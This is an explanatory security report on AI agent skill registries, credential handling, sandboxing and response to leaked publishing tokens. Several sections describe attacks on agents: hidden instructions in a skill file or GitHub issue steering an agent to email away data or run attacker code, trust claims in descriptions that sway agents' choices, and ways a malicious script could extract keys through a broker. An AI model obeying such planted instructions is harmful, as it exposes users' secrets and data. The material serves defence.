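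Skills installed before OpenClaw introduced these digests need one forced update before the check works. The client compares the digests only during updates, so an altered skill could run for months if nobody updated it.

A user can also identify a local copy of a skill by sending ClawHub the SHA-256 digest of the skill's folder. ClawHub returns the version with that digest, if it has one. This could help someone who has found an unlabelled copy of invoice-reader on an old laptop. The answer again comes from the registry, and a match means only that the copy is the same as a version ClawHub received.

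When ClawHub exports skills in bulk for researchers, it records the path, size and SHA-256 digest of each file it hosts in a signed list, and it stops the download if a file does not match. A similar signed list for each release would let users verify an installed skill without relying on a new verdict. They could confirm what the registry distributed, but not that the author had approved it.

### Resolved and self-declared sources

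ClawHub distinguishes between a source repository it has looked up and one a publisher has only named. If ClawHub found the repository, ref, commit and folder on GitHub during publication or import, and stored them, it marks the source as resolved by the server, and OpenClaw's client links to the exact commit. Otherwise, ClawHub reports the provenance as unavailable. Any address the publisher entered stays in the raw data, but the client does not present it as a verified source.

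Suppose a fraudster uploads an altered invoice-reading skill and lists the real author's repository as its source. The uploader supplies this address, so it does not give users a verified link to the real author's work. Treating self-declared addresses as unverified is sensible, because a link to a respected repository is easy to add and very persuasive.

A resolved link does not prove that the publisher owns the repository. The documented conditions do not prevent someone from importing another person's public skill unchanged. The link would then lead to the original files, but the ClawHub account would belong to the copier. A user who cares about authorship would need to check that the account and the repository belong to the same person or organisation.

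### Tokens and trusted publishing

ClawHub supports trusted publishing for plugins, which are code packages that extend OpenClaw, but its documentation does not describe it for skills. The July manual called the feature "package-only for now", and the late November publishing guide still described it only for packages. The guide's automated workflow for skills still required a stored ClawHub token.

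Anyone who steals such a token can publish a skill without access to the author's repository. The TrojanPony attacker tried to steal this kind of secret from a developer's build system. Authors who publish only occasionally can avoid the risk by uploading from their own machines and not storing a token in GitHub.

The example in the November guide adds another risk because it runs ClawHub's shared workflow from that project's main branch and passes it the author's token. Anyone who can change the branch can change the workflow that receives the token. An author can prevent this by replacing "main" with the identifier of a commit they have reviewed.

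Even with trusted publishing, plugins still need a token for some releases. The first release needs an ordinary upload, and so does any release that the workflow starts automatically when someone adds a version tag. ClawHub checks the repository and workflow filename, but checks the deployment environment only if the owner has specified one. Owners should specify one, because checking the repository and filename was not enough to stop the attack on Red Hat's npm packages.

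### Deleted skills and reused names

When an owner deletes a skill, ClawHub reserves its short name for 30 days, after which another publisher can claim it. The rule was the same in the July manual and the late November documentation. The reservation does not expire after 30 days if moderators hide a skill or remove it for security reasons, which prevents another publisher from quickly claiming the name of known malware.

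A skill's full name includes its owner, which reduces the danger. ClawHub can list @alice/invoice-reader and @bob/invoice-reader at the same time, and a user who asks for Alice's will not receive Bob's. But ClawHub still accepts some requests that give only the short name. If Alice deleted her skill and Bob later claimed the name, an old script that requested only "invoice-reader" could install Bob's. Scripts and instructions should therefore always use the full name.

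An owner can also merge one skill into another. ClawHub hides the first and redirects its name to the second, so a familiar name may lead to a different skill by the same owner. When an owner renames a skill, the old name redirects to the new one.

The rules for single versions are stricter. According to the July manual, an owner can permanently delete any version except the latest, and nobody can restore or republish a deleted version. This prevents an owner from deleting version 1.0 and releasing different files as 1.0. Outsiders have to trust ClawHub to enforce the rule, because ClawHub offers no public log of releases where they could check for a second 1.0.

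### What skills.sh records and what its audit marks mean

Vercel's registry, skills.sh, lists skills that remain in their authors' GitHub repositories. Its main evidence of who published a skill is the repository's address. Holzbauer and colleagues found that a listing does not show that the repository's owner submitted the skill.

The registry's client, Skills CLI, does not fully pin a skill. Its lockfiles hold digests but not the original commit, so the client can detect that a skill has changed but can't reliably fetch the earlier files.

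OpenClaw users who install a skill listed on skills.sh know which commit they received, because ClawHub matches the listing to an exact GitHub commit. The client downloads nothing from skills.sh. Nobody at ClawHub has examined the commit, so the skill carries the label "Not scanned by ClawHub" and keeps it through later updates.

Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, independently assess the skills on skills.sh, and their results appear on each skill's page, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. Since version 1.4.0, the client has also displayed the results before installation. The registry hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results and popularity list. Anyone who goes directly to such a skill's page sees a warning, but Vercel does not say that the client blocks the installation.

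The three companies do not always agree. On 25 March 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *socket-scan* (2026) gave the socket-scan skill a "Pass" and rated it safe, while Snyk's *socket-scan* (2026) gave it a "Fail" and rated it high risk. Both companies had noticed that the skill downloaded and ran programs from npm and that its text contained an access token. Gen described the token as a public one for demonstrations. Snyk objected that the agent would have to repeat the token in its commands, whatever the token was for.

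The auditors found much the same things but disagreed about how much they mattered. A "Pass" therefore means that one company's system judged the risk acceptable on a certain date. Socket, the third auditor, also published socket-scan, so users had good reason to check the other two results.

skills.sh also combines all three companies' results on one page, which makes disagreements easier to find. Agreement is not proof of safety, however, as the fake ponytail skill showed in November with its three passes. Vercel's announcement does not tie the results to a commit or digest either. If an author changes the skill the day after an audit, a user needs to know whether the mark refers to the old files or the new ones.

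### Agents and claims of trust

Agents often choose between skills by reading their descriptions, which publishers write themselves. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested whether an unsupported claim in the description affects the choice. They took 100 real skills from ClawHub and made four variants of each by adding one sentence to its description. Each sentence made one kind of claim:

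- the skill was the best or most efficient
- agents should always choose it
- its developers actively maintained it
- it was trusted or secure

An agent then received a task and chose between the original skill and one of the variants, which worked the same way. Each of four language models completed 2,000 trials, with five tasks for each skill. On average, the agents chose the variant 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B each chose it more than 80% of the time, so GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 must have averaged around 75% or less between them.

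The result does not directly measure the effect of the word "verified". The trust claims used phrases such as "This skill is trusted by all agents", and the 77.6% average covers all four kinds of claim, of which boasts about quality and direct orders to choose the skill had the strongest effects. Saha and colleagues report that trust claims also shifted the agents' choices, so "verified" would probably help a skill, but perhaps by less than the average suggests.

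The skill's name may also have contributed. In the researchers' printed examples, the variant's name ended in "-pro", as in travel-manager-pro, although they say that only the description differed. An agent might prefer a "pro" version whatever its description. The length of a description might also have an effect, regardless of its content. Trials with a neutral extra sentence would have helped to separate these causes. Still, the preference appeared in all four models and all five subject areas, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one model or a few skills.

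ClawHub bans some of these claims in one place, the topic labels that publishers can attach to a skill. Each skill can have up to five, and ClawHub rejects labels such as "verified", "trusted", "certified", "audited" and "official". It ignores capitalization and spacing, so "Official" and "staff pick" fail too. This stops publishers from making a label that looks like a registry badge.

The documented ban covers only topic labels, but the experiment changed descriptions. Extending the word list to descriptions would catch some false claims, but it would also reject honest sentences, such as one saying that invoice-reader compares totals with a verified purchase order. It would be more reliable for runtimes to get the verification result from a separate source and show it to the agent in a field that publishers cannot edit. The agent could then follow a rule to ignore any claim of verification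 in the description.

### The four systems compared

| System | Authorship | Contents | Change since publication | Who performs the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's catalogue | Signature leads to NVIDIA's root certificate | Public files and a skill card, all covered by the signature | Strict check detects edited, missing and added files | The user, with a separate verifier |
| GitHub's gh skill | Repository address, with no author's signature in the publishing steps | Public files, which the user can preview | Tree SHA reveals changes in the repository, and optional immutable releases prevent changes to a release | GitHub's client looks for updates, and the user inspects the files |
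| ClawHub | Publisher's account, sometimes with a resolved source commit | File list, raw text, scan results and a generated card | Install digests reveal local changes during an update | ClawHub's server gives the verdict, and OpenClaw's client compares local digests |
| skills.sh | Repository address, which the owner may not have submitted | Files in the repository and three audit results | Stored hashes can reveal changes, but the lockfile has no original commit | Three companies audit the skill, and the client compares hashes |

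Several of these services changed their rules during 2026, and much of their documentation has no publication date. The dates below show when each description applied:

| Source | Date |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA on verifying signatures | Undated, online in July 2026 |
| NVIDIA on its verified skills | Undated |
| GitHub on the launch of gh skill | 17 April 2026 |
| GitHub on the publishing command | Undated, online in May 2026 |
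| OpenClaw on publishing | Undated, online in late November 2026 |
| OpenClaw on the HTTP API | Undated, online in late November 2026 |
| OpenClaw on installing and verifying skills | Undated, online in late November 2026 |
| OpenClaw on ClawHub's command-line tool | Undated, online in July 2026 |
| OpenClaw on unsigned skills | Shipped with version 2026.6.9 |
| Vercel on security audits | Undated |
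| skills.sh on combined audit results | Undated |
| Gen Agent Trust Hub on socket-scan | 25 March 2026 |
| Snyk on socket-scan | 25 March 2026 |
| Saha and colleagues on agents' choices | May 2026 |

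## How should a skill be given secrets, and how far can it be isolated?

A skill with a known publisher and unchanged files can still do harm when it runs, especially if it has access to passwords or keys. Suppose a new version of invoice-reader also enters each invoice in the user's online accounting service. The service requires an API key, a string that proves a request comes from an authorised account. The user needs to supply the key without exposing it, and to limit the damage if the skill turns out to be malicious.

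### Keys in published skills

The author must never put a key in the skill. Everyone who installed invoice-reader would receive the key and could use the account it opens. Once a key is public, its owner has to cancel it, because removing it from the next version leaves it in the old one. If the old version is an immutable release, even the author cannot edit it. A public log that stores only digests would not reveal the key, but a key typed into a description that the log records would stay there permanently.

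*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often skills expose credentials. The team randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in the SkillsMP registry on 12 February 2026. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. The team ran each candidate in a container with Claude Code and fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in material the skill would read. Three researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously. They concluded that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 on purpose.

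Of the careless skills, 107 had keys or passwords written into their files, about 0.6% of the sample. More commonly, scripts printed them. The scripts in 352 skills exposed credentials or other sensitive values in their output, often through a forgotten debugging line. This is fairly harmless when a developer runs a script alone, but an agent's runtime puts the output into the model's context, where a later question or a hostile instruction can retrieve it. One skill for Google Workspace printed the tokens that gave access to the user's account.

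The paper says that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal execution, but by its own breakdown only 283 leaked in at least two ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked under attack and at most once in three ordinary runs. The paper also links hardcoded keys to AI coding tools because 72% of the cases showed signs of AI-assisted development. It gives no such figure for skills without hardcoded keys, so AI tools may be no more likely than people to hardcode keys.

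Snyk's researchers found a similar rate of hardcoded secrets on ClawHub. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills with fixed rules and language models, and found hardcoded secrets in 34 (0.9%), although their table gives 0.7%. Some of these were passwords that attackers had included for unlocking archives of malware, not leaked secrets. A blog post that Snyk (2026) published on the same day gives 10.9%. This is probably a copying error, because the post gives the same figure for suspicious downloads, and the researchers' own web page, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, repeats the 0.7%.

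Far more skills on ClawHub told the agent to mishandle the user's own secrets. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) counts 283 of them, or 7.1%, and quotes several:

- moltyverse-email instructed the agent to save an API key in its memory and give the user an inbox address that contained the key.
- buy-anything asked for the user's card number and security code, put them into a command, and offered to save the full card details for later purchases.
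- prompt-log exported old sessions without removing secrets, so it could copy a key from a forgotten conversation into a new document.

Snyk sells tools that look for such flaws, and the count comes from an automated scan, but the quoted instructions are plainly unsafe.

Neither study reports how many of the hardcoded keys still worked. The proportion may be small. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, of which only 2,117 were valid. Some tokens are also meant to be public, including, in Gen's judgment, the one in socket-scan.

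After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers fixed 98 of the 107 hardcoded cases (91.6%). The researchers still found removed keys in more than 50 forks, because a fork does not automatically copy later deletions from the original repository.

### Four ways to supply the accounting key

The easiest way to give a skill a key is to paste it into the conversation, so that the agent can write it into a command. The model's provider then receives the key, and the runtime may save it in the session history. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages as other places where copies can end up. If the agent passes the key to extract.py on the command line, other programs on the machine may also be able to read it.

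An environment variable can keep the key out of the conversation. The user sets ACCOUNTING_KEY before starting the agent, and extract.py reads it. But every program the runtime starts with the same environment can read it too, including the PDF library and scripts from other skills. The agent can also print the variable with a single command.

Some runtimes filter environment variables. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can remove variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names before it runs a command. This filter would miss a password inside a variable called DATABASE_URL. Codex can also start with an empty environment and add only the variables a task needs, which is safer. But once the user adds ACCOUNTING_KEY for invoice-reader, any other command with that environment can read it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that storing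 the key in a secrets manager doesn't prevent this if the manager then puts the key into the environment.

If the key is stored in a file, the operating system can control who reads it. But skills often run under the user's own account, so they can read whatever the user can. The file also stays on disk after the session, where a skill installed months later could find it. The file should at least be kept outside the skill's folder, because the author or someone who copies the skill might publish it by accident, and because an extra file would make a strict digest check fail.

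Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, trace the problem with both variables and files to one fact, that an agent able to use the key can also reveal it. A credential broker separates the two. It is a program outside the agent's sandbox that holds the key and adds it to approved requests. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* documents one for agents that run on Anthropic's platform, still in beta. For invoice-reader it would work like this:

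1. The user stores the key under the name ACCOUNTING_KEY and lists the one host that may receive it, here the invented address api.accounts.example.
2. Inside the sandbox, the variable ACCOUNTING_KEY contains a meaningless placeholder.
3. extract.py puts the placeholder in the request's header, where the service expects the key.
4. As the request leaves for the approved host, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real key.
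5. The service's reply goes back to extract.py.

A malicious script that sent the placeholder to another host would give the attacker a useless string.

| Method | Who can read the key | What a malicious skill could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | The model, its provider, and anyone with the session's history or logs | Tell the agent to repeat the key or send it to an attacker |
| Environment variable | Every program with that environment, and the model if a command prints the variable | Send the key to an attacker, who can use it from anywhere until the owner cancels it |
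| File | Every program with permission to read the file, and the model if the agent opens it | The same, even long after the session ends |
| Broker | The broker and the accounting service | Make any request that the broker approves |

### Brokers in current products

OpenAI's *Shell*, Docker's *Credentials* and the documentation of OpenClaw describe similar brokers:

| Product | What a script receives | Limits in the documentation |
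|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vaults | A placeholder | A temporary token that a service sends back is visible to the script. The broker does not work for programs that calculate a signature from the key. |
| OpenAI's hosted containers | A placeholder such as $API_KEY | The broker fills in the key only for approved domains. |
| Docker Sandboxes | A dummy value such as "proxy-managed" | Docker lets a configuration switch off the protection for some logins and send the real token into the sandbox. |
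| OpenClaw | A stand-in value, if the user has turned on the proxy | The proxy is off by default. Without it, commands do not receive stored secrets at all. |

The broker still has to get the key from somewhere. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, Docker's proxy can request it from a password manager on the user's machine when needed, so Docker's own store holds only a reference to the key.

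Kenney and colleagues tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI, on 27 September 2026. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the program making it had no key. They then looked for the key in environment variables, 12 common file locations and requests to three websites that repeat whatever they receive, but did not find it. All 16 checks gave the expected result. A separate connection to an economic data service failed because the broker put the key in a header, while the service expected it in the web address. The failure exposed nothing, but it shows that a broker has to be configured for each service. The test was small and did not cover redirected requests or an approved service that an attacker had taken over.

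### Misuse through a broker

A broker hides the key from a skill but does not stop the skill from misusing the access the key gives. A malicious invoice-reader could download every invoice in the account, or change a supplier's bank details so that the next payment goes to the attacker. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a similar proxy for agents in healthcare, acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the agent can still use the proxy.

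Kenney and colleagues scored the risk from eight threats, out of 25, before and after adding a broker. The risk from keys pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from connections with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgments, but the smaller reduction makes sense because a key that can delete records can still delete them when a broker supplies it.

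A malicious script can also steal data through an approved service. It could put the attacker's own accounting key in the header instead of the placeholder and upload the user's invoices to the attacker's account. The request would go to the approved host, so a broker that only replaces placeholders would let it through. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, prevents this for requests to AI models by removing any credential the agent supplied before adding the real one. Brokers for other services should do the same.

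A script might even recover the key itself by saving a note in the accounting service with the placeholder in its text. If the broker replaces placeholders in request bodies, the service will store the real key in the note. The script can then read the key back, because Anthropic's broker makes substitutions only in outgoing requests, not in responses. Users can prevent this by restricting substitution to headers, but by default Anthropic's broker also makes substitutions in request bodies.

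A service's reply can also expose a key. OpenAI's example sends a test key to httpbin.org, a website that returns the headers it receives. Unless OpenAI's broker also removes keys from replies, the reply would expose the key to the model. Approved services should therefore not return credentials in their replies.

The best protection is a key with limited permissions. If the accounting service can issue a key that only allows looking up suppliers and creating draft invoices, a malicious skill cannot use it to pay anyone. If the service offers only keys with full access, the broker can inspect each request and reject anything except those two operations. Jin and colleagues propose a broker that offers the agent a few narrowly defined actions instead of general access. They have built a prototype, but the paper describes only a plan for evaluating it, so its resistance to attack remains uncertain.

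### Consent when an update asks for a new secret

The next version of invoice-reader might also request a key to the user's cloud storage. The author may want to archive the invoices there, but someone who stole the author's publishing credentials might add the same request. The user agreed to give the skill only an accounting key, so the runtime should ask the user again before the new version can use the cloud key.

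Li and colleagues describe a skill containing working ransomware, which security researchers demonstrated in December 2025. After the user approved it once, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without another prompt.

A useful consent request would name the new secret, the service it gives access to and the hosts that would receive it. It should appear in the runtime's own window, because the skill's author controls anything the skill displays. The runtime should also request consent when an update uses an existing key with a new host or for a new kind of operation, such as making payments. If the user refuses or nobody is there to answer, the old version can stay installed.

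Consent has little value if the skill can get the secret anyway. When the cloud key is already in the environment, the new version can read it without declaring that it does. With a broker, the key stays unavailable until the user connects it to the skill. Instructions in a malicious SKILL.md could still lead the agent to ask for a password in the conversation, so users should avoid typing secrets there, whatever reason the agent gives.

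Registries can check for excessive requests before users see them, as NVIDIA does with SkillSpector. If a skill only reads invoices but requests a cloud key, a reviewer would have good reason to question its author.

### Isolation during building and signing

A skill's author also has secrets to protect, because preparing a release can involve tests and packages that strangers wrote, and any of that code could read a signing key in the same environment. Chen and colleagues found a skill for packaging Mac applications that wrote a private signing key in plain text to /tmp, a folder that programs on the machine share. They warn that another program could have copied the key before the skill deleted it and then signed software in the developer's name.

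Keyless signing avoids a permanent key, but malicious code can steal the workflow's identity token while the workflow is running, as it did in the attack on TanStack. The author can reduce this risk by dividing the release between two jobs on separate machines:

| | Test job | Signing job |
|---|---|---|
| Code it runs | extract.py, its tests and the PDF library | Only the signing program |
| Identity token | None | Available |
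| Shared cache | None with the signing job | None with the test job |
| Output | Pass or fail | A signed manifest |

For compiled software, the signing job usually has to accept a finished program from a build job, so a malicious build step could still get its own files signed. Because invoice-reader needs no compiling, the signing job can take its three files directly from a commit the author has reviewed and sign a manifest of them. A malicious test could then block the release or let a faulty one through, but it could not add anything to the release.

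### Isolation during installation

Copying invoice-reader's three files to disk runs no code, but installing its PDF library might. Some skills also require packages from several package managers, each with its own rules on installation scripts, so turning off scripts in npm doesn't stop a Python package from running a build program.

A runtime can install the dependencies in a temporary container that has no secrets or user documents and can connect only to the package registry. It can then make the installed packages read-only and use them in a second container. This limits what an installation script can steal, but extract.py will later load the same library with whatever access the skill has then.

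OpenAI's hosted containers, which can run skills, have no outbound network access by default. An administrator must approve a list of domains for the organisation before a developer can permit any of them for a particular request. Guo (2026), in *Shell + Skills + Compaction*, an article for OpenAI, calls skills with open network access a high-risk path for data theft and recommends allowing as few domains as possible for each task.

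Even a short list of permitted domains can let stolen data out. One of OpenAI's examples permits PyPI's two domains and github.com so that the agent can install packages and read release pages. But anyone can open a GitHub account, so a malicious script could send stolen data to a repository there. OpenAI itself advises against permitting any domain that an attacker could use to receive data.

### A permission set for invoice-reader

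Isolation matters most on developers' own machines, where, as Datadog Security Labs points out, coding agents often work alongside GitHub tokens and cloud credentials. A reasonable permission set for invoice-reader would be:

| Resource | Allow | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | The skill's folder, its installed packages and one folder of invoices | Login keys, browser data, other projects and other skills |
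| Writing files | One output folder | The skill's own folder and the agent's settings and memory |
| Network | api.accounts.example | All other hosts |
| Accounting operations | Look up a supplier, create a draft invoice | Delete records, change bank details, make payments |
| Secrets | The accounting key, through a broker and only in headers | All others |
| Agent's tools | Read the permitted files, run extract.py | General shell commands, email, web browsing |

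The skill format has no field for a list like this, so a user or company would have to enter the rules in the runtime's settings. Some skills instead approve broad use of tools in advance. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) included such skills among the security exposures it found in 409 public agent setups, 15.4% of those it examined.

The network rule should match the broker's list of hosts. According to Anthropic, if a user stores the accounting key without restricting its hosts, only the sandbox's network policy limits where the key can go.

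OpenShell could enforce most of these rules. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell uses Linux features to limit which files a program can open and to prevent it from gaining higher privileges. It also blocks any network connection unless a rule matches both the destination and the program making the request. For a Python script, that program would probably be Python itself, so another Python script in the same sandbox could use invoice-reader's connection. Giving each skill a separate sandbox would prevent this.

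In the OpenClaw version of this system, NVIDIA lets an operator approve new network destinations while the agent is working, but changing the file restrictions requires a new sandbox. Approving a destination on the spot is convenient when a task fails for lack of access. But that is also when the user is most likely to give a malicious skill the access it needs, because they are trying to finish the job.

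### The skill's text in the shared context

A container confines the skill's scripts, but the text of SKILL.md enters the same context as the user's other work. If a malicious version contained an instruction to send the invoices to an outsider, the agent could follow it using an email tool that the user had provided for other tasks. That tool runs outside the skill's container, so the limits on extract.py would not apply to it.

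Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, give a formal rule for when a runtime may activate a skill:

T(skill) ⊆ T(permitted)

Every tool the skill declares must be among the tools permitted at that moment. This rule would stop invoice-reader if it declared a payment tool in a session that did not allow payments. But a malicious skill could declare only a file reader and then tell the agent to use the email tool. To prevent that, the runtime would also have to withdraw every tool the skill had not declared. Even then, the skill's instructions could still be in the context after the task, when the email tool became available again.

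It is safer to run invoice-reader in a separate session with only its own tools and the invoices. That session would return the supplier, date, total and tax to the main one. A separate agent within the same session may not be enough, because Anthropic's vault credentials apply to every thread in a multi-agent session.

The runtime can check that the returned date is a date and that the amounts are numbers before the main agent reads them. The supplier's name is harder to check because it is free text and could contain an instruction. The runtime could compare it with a list of known suppliers and ask the user about any new name. Some risk would remain wherever the main agent had to read free text, and Kenney and colleagues note that no published defence fully prevents prompt injection. A separate session is also less convenient, because the agent reading the invoices would lack anything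 the user had said in the main conversation unless someone passed it on.

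## What must be replaced when a publishing credential or signing key leaks?

After a leak, the owner has to cancel the old credential everywhere it works and find out what anyone did with it, because issuing a new one does neither. In at least three incidents in the first half of 2026, companies replaced some exposed credentials but left others working, and attackers then published malicious releases or copied private code.

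The response depends on what leaked:

| What leaked | What the attacker can do | What to cancel or replace | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry token | Publish from any computer | The token | Every release since the leak |
| GitHub account behind a publishing workflow | Have the real workflow release altered files, with valid provenance | The account's password, sessions, tokens and login keys, and the registry's link to the workflow | Unfamiliar commits, workflows and collaborators |
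| Long-lived signing key | Sign any files and write any date in them | The key, in every installer that trusts it | The date of each existing signature |
| Secrets on a user's machine | Log in wherever the secrets work | Every secret the malicious skill could read | Activity in each account since the skill first ran |

If an attacker controls the GitHub account behind a trusted publishing workflow, the author can delete the registry's link to that workflow. For plugins on ClawHub, OpenClaw explains that this stops the registry from issuing new upload credentials. Credentials already issued may work until they expire, so the author should wait until then before reviewing releases.

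### A leaked token for invoice-reader, day by day

Suppose the author of invoice-reader publishes it on ClawHub through a GitHub workflow that holds a ClawHub token.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A malicious test package in the workflow copies the token |
| 2 | The author releases version 1.2 |
| 3 | The attacker releases a false version 1.3 |
| 5 | A user reports version 1.3 to the author |

On day 5 the author should take these steps, in this order:

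1. Stop publishing. The author turns off the workflow, so that the malicious package cannot steal the next token too. Hiding the skill on ClawHub also protects new users at once, and the author can undo it later.
2. Revoke the old token at the registry. Deleting it from the workflow's settings is not enough, because the attacker has a copy.
3. Confirm that the old token no longer works. The author logs in with it and runs `clawhub whoami`, which asks ClawHub to check the token. The result should be a refusal, not a network error.
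4. Issue a new token from a clean machine, meaning one that never ran the malicious package. The author also removes the package from the workflow before storing the new token there.
5. Review every release since day 1. The command `clawhub inspect` can list them, and the author compares the files in each with a commit they have reviewed. Version 1.2 needs this check too, because the malicious package was in the workflow that released it.
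6. Withdraw version 1.3. The author first saves a copy and its digest, because OpenClaw warns that nobody can restore a deleted version. ClawHub also refuses to delete the latest version, so the author has to publish the good files again as 1.4 before deleting 1.3.
7. Notify the people who installed it. The notice should give the version, its digest, the dates, what the code did and which secrets to replace.

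If the author issued a new token without revoking the stolen one, both would work, and the attacker could release a false 1.5 on day 6. For authors moving from tokens to trusted publishing, npm recommends revoking the old tokens only after setting up the new method and checking that it works. That order avoids an interruption and makes sense when nobody has stolen a token, but after a theft the author should revoke first and accept the interruption.

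The third step is difficult if nobody has a copy of the old token, because GitHub does not display stored secrets. The author can still run the test in a separate workflow that does nothing else.

### Incomplete rotations at Cline, Trivy and Grafana

Cline distributes the command-line version of its coding agent through npm. In December 2025, it added a GitHub workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues and could run shell commands. Anyone could open an issue, and Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that instructions in an issue's title could have led Claude to run an attacker's code. That code could then have used a shared cache to reach the workflow that held Cline's publishing tokens.

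The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. To confirm the deletion, it checked npm's page of the organisation's tokens, which showed none active but did not list the exposed one.

On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines without asking. The harm was small, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the release matched the previous one. Cline revoked the token and published a clean version about eight hours later. Its staff now have to test the old credential itself rather than rely on a dashboard.

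Cline's review of its releases is a good model for the fifth step. The review went back to 21 December, when Cline added the faulty workflow, rather than only to the day of the false release. Cline matched each version of its editor extensions to a git tag and a workflow run, and compared its npm packages with the source code file by file.

Trivy is a free security scanner from Aqua Security. In late February 2026, attackers extracted a privileged access token from its GitHub workflows. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced credentials. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version, 0.69.4, and redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub add-on to code that stole secrets.

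Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) attributes the second attack to credentials that were still valid after the replacement. The project's GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), adds that the team did not revoke all the credentials at the same time. The process took a few days, during which the attacker could have used an old token to copy the new secrets.

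The advisory presents this only as a possibility. In *20 Days Later*, an outside analysis from the day after the attack, Proulx (2026) found signs that the team had replaced the main stolen token around 28 February, but considered it an open question how the attacker got back in. A team can still guard against the route in the advisory by revoking every old credential before storing new ones anywhere an intruder could read them.

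On 22 March the attacker returned, published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. The project eventually revoked all its existing credentials. itaysk (2026) announced in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* that no credential issued before the reset was still valid.

The Trivy attacker also interfered with the warnings to users. According to Proulx, the attacker used the project's bot account to delete the discussion of the February break-in, and 47 accounts then buried the replacement thread in generic praise within 12 seconds. An author should therefore also post the notice somewhere that the compromised account cannot edit.

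The third company, Grafana Labs, replaced its credentials after the TanStack malware ran on its build machines on 11 May, but missed one. Three days later an attacker used it to start copying all of Grafana's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana did not pay. This time Grafana went beyond the credentials it knew were affected and suspended all its GitHub applications within about three and a half hours of confirming the break-in. Suspending them all is disruptive, but Grafana's first attempt shows how easily a team can misjudge which credentials an intruder has.

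### Users who ran the malicious version

Anyone who ran the false 1.3 has also had secrets leaked. Updating to 1.4 does not make those secrets safe again, and may not remove everything the malware installed. On developers' machines, the malicious Trivy program left a script running in the background that looked for more programs to download. If a user changed their passwords on such a machine, the attacker could steal the new ones.

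Responders therefore have to secure the infected machine before they replace credentials. When the TanStack malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers in May, the company isolated the computers, ended the users' sessions and replaced all credentials in the affected repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Ending sessions matters because a stolen session can stay valid after a password change.

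The user should then use a different machine to replace every secret the skill could have read. Aqua's list for Trivy users includes cloud credentials, login keys, package registry tokens, database passwords and VPN settings. Accounts that can reset other accounts, such as email, are a sensible place to start. A cryptocurrency key can't be revoked, so its owner has to move the money to a new wallet. If the user supplied the accounting key through a broker, the skill probably never had it, but the user should still check the accounting service for requests they did not make.

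Credentials may have been stolen even if there is no visible evidence. The Trivy malware created a public repository called tpcp-docs in the victim's own GitHub account and put the stolen data there, but only if its normal upload failed, so most victims would have found nothing.

Some users of invoice-reader will also publish other skills. They have to treat their own publishing tokens as leaked and follow the same seven steps. Aqua warned that attackers were already using stolen npm tokens to spread malware through more packages.

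### Old signatures and trustworthy timestamps

A signing key is easy to overlook during a clean-up. Proulx reported that the malicious Trivy build had access to the key that signs some of Trivy's Linux packages, and that the project had not replaced this key by 20 March. The key had been in use since 2019.

Replacing such a key raises the question of what to do with the signatures it has already made. Suppose a thief steals the signing key for invoice-reader on day 1. The thief can sign a malicious file and write last year's date in its manifest, so an installer can't rely on that date. It needs a timestamp from an independent service or a public log, which records that the signature existed at a certain time. The installer can then apply this rule:

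```
accept an old signature only if
    the signature is valid, and
    its independent timestamp is earlier than the earliest possible theft
```

Applied to four releases, the rule gives these results:

| Release | Date in the manifest | Independent timestamp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 days before the theft | 60 days before the theft | Accept |
| 1.1 | 30 days before the theft | None | Reject until the author signs it again |
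| 1.2 | Day 2 | Day 2 | Reject until the author signs it again |
| False 1.3 | 10 days before the theft | Day 3 | Reject |

Version 1.1 is genuine, but without a timestamp the installer cannot distinguish it from a backdated forgery. The author has to compare it with a trusted copy and sign it again with the new key. If the author has abandoned the skill, nobody can do this, and users can no longer verify the release.

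The cutoff has to be the earliest date the credential or key could have been stolen, which may be before the first visible attack. Trivy's advisory tells users to verify version 0.69.2 by checking that its signature dates from 1 March, before the attack on 19 March. But the attackers first broke in during late February, so the signature date alone does not rule out tampering. The project lists 0.69.2 as safe, and nobody has reported a problem with it.

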